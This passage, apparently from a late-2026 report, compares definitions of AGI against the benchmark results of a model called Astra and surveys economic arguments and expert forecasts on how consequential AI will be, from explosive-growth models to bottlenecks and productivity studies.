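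Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call. Other companies can build something similar. With Nvidia's own software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

The two set-ups also bear on GPT-5's zero for long-term memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, provided that it can learn from people and adapt. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a real gap. Brockman's view makes more sense for judging whether a machine can do a job, because plenty of capable people rely on notes. But the notes have to be good enough for the job, and in the standard set-up, Astra relied on its own notes and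 did far worse than the version with its full reasoning.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation did not claim that Astra met this definition, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But moves are only one measure of efficiency, and even the cheapest run cost more than $17,000. Walsh said that the test covers fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, but leaves out much of the rest of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

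Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University complained more generally about rerunning tests until the score improves, which they called "benchmaxxing". OpenAI changed several published scores around the launch. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the public version gave 99.9. Both figures appear in the foundation's table, for maximum and high effort respectively, so here OpenAI seems simply to have switched to the better run. That is a fair reason to distrust small differences between models, but it can't explain a rise from below 1 per cent.

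### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus responded to Huang with a list he had drawn up in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success at eight of these ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
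| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| Best in the world | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs at least a 91 per cent chance of success (20/22) to break even. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggested might be $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on advances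 in hardware.

Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so to reach the threshold of eight a machine would also need at least two achievements that hardly anyone manages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that by citing them Marcus moved away from the definition he had helped to write in *A Definition of AGI*. The objection is right about the threshold. Passing it would be excellent evidence of general ability, but a machine could fall short and still match most people.

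The first six tasks are a better guide to the human level. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for the video-game task, although commercial games are faster and messier than turn-based puzzles. The legal task is less certain. A legal software company that tested Astra praised it for separating established facts from unsupported assumptions. But when the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models invent answers, Astra's rate was 51 per cent, which is much better than Sol's 92 per cent but still alarming for legal work that has to cite real cases.

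### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September, two days after Huang's post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen this problem about prime numbers in 2014 as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict.

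These results made part of the reply to Chen and colleagues out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had dismissed AI's earlier solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as mostly quick searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems were obscure rather than deep. Neither criticism applies to Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated outstanding mathematicians for generations. AI can now produce intellectual work at the highest human level.

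Yet the results make little difference under most of the definitions. *A Definition of AGI* had already given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its score. Mathematical research is a tiny share of economically valuable work. In DeepMind's terms, the proofs show superhuman performance in a narrow field, which is not enough to make a system general.

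They matter most for the Marcus and Brundage list. Astra turned the Navier–Stokes proof into a form a computer could check. This is the tenth task, but the judges' test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. The proof itself may count as a Nobel-quality discovery. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, qualifies, and whether people contributed little enough. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

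AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found the proof. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, and only indirectly about Astra, the product that Huang and Brockman were discussing. Goertzel had tried only Astra, so his remark about a missing creative spark is only indirect evidence about what OpenAI can build.

### Ordinary work

Astra's results were much less impressive on office work, where it failed more often than an employer would tolerate from a person. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business processes across several applications. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where it took about 40 minutes per task. These results were better than Sol's on the same kind of work.

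Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a test built from workplace tasks in 44 occupations, and on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. TNW puts the drop on workplace tasks at about 80 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. If the scale works as it does in chess, a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer Astra's about 39 per cent of the time. OpenAI created GDPval, which is the obvious test of the definition in its charter, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra.

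AI agents also struggle with longer, more open-ended work. Buntz describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced complete papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and reviewers rejected the papers. Similarly, inside OpenAI, agents working alone failed at most real research tasks of a few hours.

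A simple errand can be just as awkward. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg he had to supervise it for three hours.

How can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem and still need help with playlists? Part of the answer is that a computer can check a proof. Suppose that each attempt at some difficult step has only a 1 per cent chance of success, and that agents make 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

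1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996 per cent

When answers are easy to check, a machine can make any number of attempts and discard the failures. A company can't handle a customer's complaint a thousand times and keep the best version, and it often can't tell straight away which version was best. A machine can therefore reach the top of a field where checking is easy and still be an unreliable office worker. This is a serious shortcoming under any definition of human-level AI based on work, because most jobs involve long stretches in which other people assume the worker is getting things right.

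### The definitions compared

The table applies the main definitions to the AI systems of December 2026. "Untested" means that no result yet settles the matter.

| Definition or test | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast: fool an average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes | Met | GPT-4.5 did so in 2025, with and without a persona |
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Met | Language models have done this for several years |
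| Chen and colleagues: general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another | Met, in the authors' view | Critics dispute how reliable the models are in new situations |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level: equal to the median skilled adult at most tasks | Partly met | Models reach this in many mental tasks, but no set of tests covers most tasks |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | Partly met | Astra mastered unfamiliar puzzle games, which are a small part of "any skill" |
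| OpenAI's charter: outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not met | Astra fails most multi-step business processes, and robots can't do most manual work |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100% across ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5; Astra untested | GPT-5 scored 57%, and the paper is older than Astra |
| Huang's standard of March 2026: an AI creates a billion-dollar company | Not met | No AI has built one by itself |
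| HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not met | Machines are too unreliable at long tasks and lack physical skill |
| Bostrom's superintelligence: much smarter than the best people in practically every field | Not met | AI has outdone the best people on some famous problems in mathematics, but not in practically every field |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Untested | The judges have not ruled |
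| The Kapor bet: a two-hour Turing test by the end of 2029 | Untested | The published five-minute tests are far easier |

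## 2017 to 2026: measuring how consequential AI is

Kurzweil's claim that strong AI is the century's most important transformation needs its own measure, separate from definitions of human-level intelligence. Electricity changed the world without meeting any such definition, and a machine that met them all would matter little if nobody used it. People have judged AI by its effects on economic output, health, the power of states and the risk of catastrophe, and it does not rank first on all of these measures.

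### AI and its rivals

Clean energy is probably AI's strongest rival in its potential effect on economic output. The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, and cheap solar power can lower the cost of almost everything that runs on electricity, including AI. But people still have to put cheap energy to use, whereas AI might eventually do the work itself. AI's possible effect on output is therefore much larger, and most of the economic debate is about whether that effect will happen.

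On health, biotechnology is well ahead. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year, and no AI system has saved lives on a similar scale. Forecasts for the rest of the century are more favourable to AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at most mental and physical work. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 after slow progress and to 95 after rapid progress. The ten-year difference is nearly as large as the American gain between 1946 and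 2023. However, much of it would presumably come from AI helping to develop drugs and gene therapies, so it would be hard to divide the credit between AI and biotechnology.

Nuclear weapons are AI's obvious rival as the technology that most affects power among states. They were invented in the twentieth century, but they qualify if the ranking is based on a technology's effects during this century. Governments have begun to treat AI similarly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order shows that officials think AI could greatly help a rival country, but it does not show that AI has already changed the balance of power.

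AI could also change who holds power inside a country. Without any assumption about AI, the institute's median expert expected about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as now. If AI progressed rapidly, experts put the chance that at least two more would become authoritarian at roughly 25 per cent.

AI is one of several possible causes of global catastrophe, along with nuclear war and pandemics. The institute asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and a 15 per cent chance of one from any cause. In the slow scenario, the chance of an AI catastrophe was 2 per cent, and AI accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total risk. AI is therefore the leading threat in these forecasts only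 if progress is rapid, and in 2025 the panel put the chance of that at 23 per cent. Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events, so the comparison between the scenarios is more useful than the estimate for either one.

### The wait for electricity

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads the industries that use it to make inventions of their own. In a 2026 paper for EIG, an American economic research group, the economist Chad Syverson calls AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology", after the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer. Those three earlier technologies eventually made productivity grow faster. But Syverson doesn't think anyone can yet be certain whether AI has affected productivity across the whole economy, because AI is so new and productivity is hard to measure.

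Electricity took about forty years to greatly raise manufacturing productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

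A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity simply replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. This usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

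If AI follows this pattern, a company that gives its staff a chatbot is like a factory that only replaced its steam engine. To make larger gains, it would have to redesign its work around what AI can do. A small effect on productivity in the first few years is therefore weak evidence against AI's importance. It isn't evidence in favour either, because technologies that never became important also had small effects at first.

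### Transformative AI and the most important century

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Unlike AGI, transformative AI is defined without comparing machines to people. Cotra's threshold of 20 to 30 per cent annual economic growth later made it easier to measure.

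In a series of essays in 2021, Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in human history. He began with the present rate of economic growth, which feels normal but can't last. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. People alive today therefore live in an unusual period whatever happens with AI.

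Karnofsky then considered AI that could automate most of the work of advancing science and technology. Copies of it could do centuries of research in a few years or decades, and might allow civilisation to spread through the galaxy. The people or machines that controlled the technology at that point might be able to fix their values and institutions in place for a very long time. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

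The philosopher William MacAskill had objected to claims of this kind. Humanity may last for millions of years, he argued, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the most influential time were now, and we should believe that only on very strong evidence. Karnofsky's point about growth partly answers this by showing that the last few centuries are already highly unusual. But the fact that growth has to stop within 10,000 years doesn't mean that anything special has to happen before 2100. Karnofsky's conclusion requires both that research be automated this century and that the consequences be ones later generations can't undo. If they could undo them, AI could make people enormously richer and still resemble the Industrial Revolution more than a turning point for all of history.

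### The case for explosive growth

Karnofsky also prompted his colleague Tom Davidson to investigate whether economics rules out such rapid change. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defined explosive growth as 30 per cent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 23 years. At 30 per cent, it would double every two years and eight months. At that pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which Davidson dates from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years.

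His main argument runs as follows:

1. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Growth sped up as a result. The world economy took around 3,000 years to double ten thousand years ago, and only 20 to 30 years by 1900.
2. From about 1880, people in richer countries chose to have fewer children as they became wealthier. New ideas then produced richer people instead of more people, and growth stopped accelerating.
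3. AI that could replace human workers, including scientists and people who start companies, would restore the old loop. More output would buy more computers, which would run more AI workers. They would produce more output and more ideas, including ideas for better chips and software.
4. The workforce would therefore grow faster than any human population could, and economic growth would accelerate again.

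Davidson supports the historical part with a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that developed in isolation. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match would happen by chance only 1 time in 120, but five regions is a small sample, and estimates of ancient populations are rough. Other economists attribute the acceleration to a single change around the time of the Industrial Revolution, in which case AI would not necessarily repeat it.

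Davidson gave explosive growth by 2100 a probability of at least 10 per cent, with a central estimate of about 25 per cent. He thought stagnation, with the economy doubling only about every 50 years, was more likely, at around 40 per cent. His report makes a serious case that explosive growth is possible, but people sometimes cite it as a prediction that such growth will happen.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, were more confident and gave about even odds by the end of the century. Their first model has two equations. Y is output, K is all the machines in the economy, including computers running AI workers, A is the level of technology, and R is the amount invested in research:

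Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

The A^φ in the second equation makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. Growth still accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1. American data suggest that λ/φ is about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. This means that doubling the number of machines and AI workers must raise output by more than about 60 per cent (2^0.68 ≈ 1.6). That is a fairly low bar, but an economy could fall below it if land, energy or something else that is hard to multiply became scarce enough.

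A second model assumes no technological progress and relies on AI workers being cheap. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, the computing needed for one AI worker costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if the economy invested at least 20 per cent of its output, as many countries do. But if the brain does 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They estimate that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, so the cost would take about eight years to fall to $15,000. The calculation also leaves out the robots that AI workers would need for physical jobs.

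### Bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones explained how extensive automation could occur without making growth explode. They built on an observation the economist William Baumol made in the 1960s: when one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming is far more productive than it was in 1800 and now accounts for a tiny part of spending in rich countries. Aghion and colleagues wrote that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

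Suppose a company develops drugs, which requires design and testing in equal measure. If design runs at speed *a* and testing at speed *b*, the company's output is their harmonic mean:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Both speeds start at 1, so output is 1. AI then speeds up design but not testing. The last column assumes the company can move staff and equipment freely from design to testing.

| Speed-up in design | Output if staff stay where they are | Output if staff can move |
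|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 |

As with instant coding in AI research, doing half of the work infinitely fast can only double output. If all the designers can become testers, testing goes twice as fast and output reaches at most four times its old level. Output can rise further only if AI speeds up testing too.

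The same formula can be applied to a whole economy. If AI does everything except a fraction *f* of the tasks, output can rise by a factor of up to 1/f if workers stay put and 1/f² if they can move. If they can move, the limit is 4 when half the tasks are left and 100 when a tenth are left, a figure Erdil and Besiroglu use to support the case for explosive growth. A hundredfold rise would mean growth of 30 per cent a year over about 17 years, or a little under 10 per cent a year over 50. Both sides therefore use essentially the same mathematics, but they disagree about how much work AI will be unable to do, how badly the economy needs that work, and how long the rest will take to automate. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might well not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed out of reach and other tasks were very poor substitutes for them.

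Aghion and colleagues also describe an economy that automates a fixed share of its remaining human tasks every year, forever. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, although they do a shrinking fraction of the tasks. Their work becomes more valuable because everything else is so cheap.

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to measure this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the American economy had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then. In simulations based on these results, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth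 explodes, but not until around 2060.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti call one of its measurements heroic because they asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated each year. But in the simulations, bottlenecks can postpone an explosion by decades even if they don't prevent it.

Bottlenecks limit AI's contribution to growth more than they limit the harm it can do. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every link in a chain is essential, breaking one can do enormous damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software might do little for growth but still help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore become one of the century's most dangerous technologies well before it becomes one of the most productive.

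### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used a result called Hulten's theorem. It says that when costs fall in one part of the economy, total productivity rises by roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. Acemoglu calculated the effect over ten years in three steps:

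1. AI could affect tasks that make up about 20 per cent of the economy. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of these, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy.
2. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested that AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the total saving was about 14.4 per cent.
3. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a rise in productivity of 0.66 per cent.

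That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that were unusually easy for AI to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. The estimates differ so much because the method multiplies several uncertain numbers. If companies could profitably use AI for half the economy and save half the cost, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent over the decade, although Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small changes.

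Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable guide to how the chatbots of 2023 might affect an economy that otherwise stayed much the same. It is much less useful for judging the effects of agents that can work for hours by themselves. It also leaves out new scientific discoveries, because he considered it unlikely that AI would transform research within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that view harder to defend, although a proof about prime numbers does not quickly raise productivity.

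### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant that people can remain in control of AI and that it will change the economy over decades. They also consider technologies as important as electricity and the internet normal. Researchers can improve AI methods very quickly, but somebody then has to turn those methods into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and professionals have good reasons to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

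In their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project argued that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, often because workers started using it without waiting for their employers. A deeper disagreement concerns AI research. If AI can improve AI, a company can do this in its own offices, however long hospitals and insurers take to reorganise.

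In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a list of points they agreed on. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. Both sides kept their main forecasts, but the statement narrowed their dispute to whether strong AGI was likely soon.

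Events since then support part of each view. AI methods improved greatly in 2026, but agents still failed at many ordinary office tasks and robots remained rare, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The apparent speed-up in Anthropic's own research fits their view less well, because it happened ahead of the rest of the economy.

### Productivity and jobs

AI has already made workers in some jobs clearly more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. An effect on the whole economy is much harder to find. According to Murphy and colleagues, generative AI assisted with about 4.1 per cent of American working hours in November 2024. As a rough calculation, if AI raised output by 15 per cent in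 those hours, total output would rise by only 0.6 per cent, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects an economy. The median expert on the panel expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of hours by 2030, which would add 2.7 per cent to total output if the gain per hour were still 15 per cent.

The evidence on employment also shows small effects overall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

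Young workers may be an exception. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined American payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Murphy and colleagues note that wages for the affected workers seem to have risen. If companies simply wanted fewer beginners, wages should have fallen, so part of the explanation may be that fewer people were applying.

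### Spending is not benefit

Spending on AI is much easier to see than its benefits. Private investment in AI was $130 billion in 2024, excluding most spending by listed companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that AI-related categories accounted for 92 per cent of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Some of that money and labour would have gone elsewhere without AI, so Furman attributed roughly half of economic growth to the boom.

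These figures don't show that AI has made anyone more productive. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if it later stands empty. Electricity is an input, so its use doesn't measure AI's benefits either. The panel's organisers estimated that AI used about 1 per cent of American electricity in 2024, and the median expert expected 7 per cent in 2030. If engineers halved the power needed to run the same models, that share would fall even though people would get the same benefits from less electricity.

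Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay only for what they expect to be worth the price. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 is a sign of value, though some of AI companies' customers are start-ups spending their investors' money. Revenue also leaves out the value people get from AI for free, such as help with a letter to a landlord, and so does GDP. A 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke found that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that July, and that more than 70 per cent of their messages were unrelated to paid work.

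Economists can estimate this hidden benefit by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up a product. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the average answer among American chatbot users.

| Technology | Value to an average user, per year |
|---|---:|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| AI chatbots, prediction for 2026 | $5,400 |
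| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| AI chatbots, prediction for 2030 after rapid progress | About $18,000 |

The comparison is loose because the figures for older technologies come from experiments reported in 2019 that used different methods. The chatbot figures are only experts' guesses about what users would say, and a few very heavy users raise the average. Still, $5,400 is more than twenty times the price of a year's subscription at a typical $20 a month, which suggests that revenue greatly understates the benefit to users. The figure also places the chatbots of 2026 among useful internet services, well below the value they would need to count as the technology of the century.

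Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that free products would hide a very large effect. They cite a study in which counting free online content would have raised measured American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Surveys of what people would accept to give up similar products produce very different estimates, so the size of the hidden benefit is uncertain. Even so, statisticians would find it hard to miss an economy growing by 30 per cent a year.

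### Science and medicine

AI's contribution to science grew faster than experts expected. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved two in 2026. In the panel's slow scenario for 2030, scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories, but AI's progress in mathematics had already exceeded that scenario by 2026.

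Medicine moves more slowly because every treatment has to be tested on people. Murphy and colleagues describe a study that found 67 AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials at the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed the first phase, which mainly checks safety, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 per cent for drugs in the past. In the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, close to the usual rate. The numbers are small, but AI seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at choosing the right biological target.

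In the United States, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the start of the first phase of trials to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would reach patients around 2037. AI might eventually shorten trials by predicting which drugs will fail, but someone would first have to show that the predictions were reliable. The testing bottleneck from the drug company example makes a large effect on health by 2030 unlikely, even if AI becomes superb at biology.

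The experts disagree sharply about what happens after that. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10 per cent. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly and 1.65 million if it progressed slowly, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. But many forecasters pointed out that people die of these diseases largely because of poverty and weak health systems, so new drugs may not be what is most needed.

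### How experts rank AI among technologies

The most direct test of Kurzweil's ranking is to ask people to compare AI with earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with the Technological Richter Scale, asking for "the probability for AI achieving the following levels of net impact on human society" by the end of 2040.

| Level | Description | Examples given to the panel |
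|---:|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | An event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

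The panel began with 339 experts. The institute weights each profession equally and found few significant differences between their forecasts. This makes the results harder to dismiss as the enthusiasm of people who build AI. Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades, co-wrote the first report.

In that first round, in summer 2025, experts gave AI a 32 per cent chance of reaching at least Level 9, compared with 22 per cent among the public. By spring 2026 the experts' figure was 35 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38 to 53 per cent. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" nine months later. The public's answers hardly changed, with an average level of 7.25.

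An average near Level 8 can mislead because the scale is roughly logarithmic. A typical expert thinks AI will most likely have an impact similar to that of electricity. But if each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' probabilities imply an average impact about 14 times that of electricity, and around four-fifths of this comes from the 11 per cent chance of Level 10. The institute will never score these answers because it considers the question too subjective to resolve. The term "net impact" also leaves it unclear how to count harm. A technology that killed a tenth of humanity would surely rank high, though some people might read "net" as benefits minus harms.

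The panel's growth forecasts are much more cautious than its rankings. Even after rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. Growth of 5 per cent would be remarkable but far from explosive, doubling an economy every 14 years instead of every 35 at the recent rate. The two sets of answers can be consistent. The Industrial Revolution counts as Level 9 even though Britain's economy grew by only 1 or 2 per cent a year for most of it, because that growth continued for two centuries. AI has only until 2040 to reach the same level. Experts who expect it to do so without explosive growth must be counting effects on science, politics, work or safety that would not show up in output.
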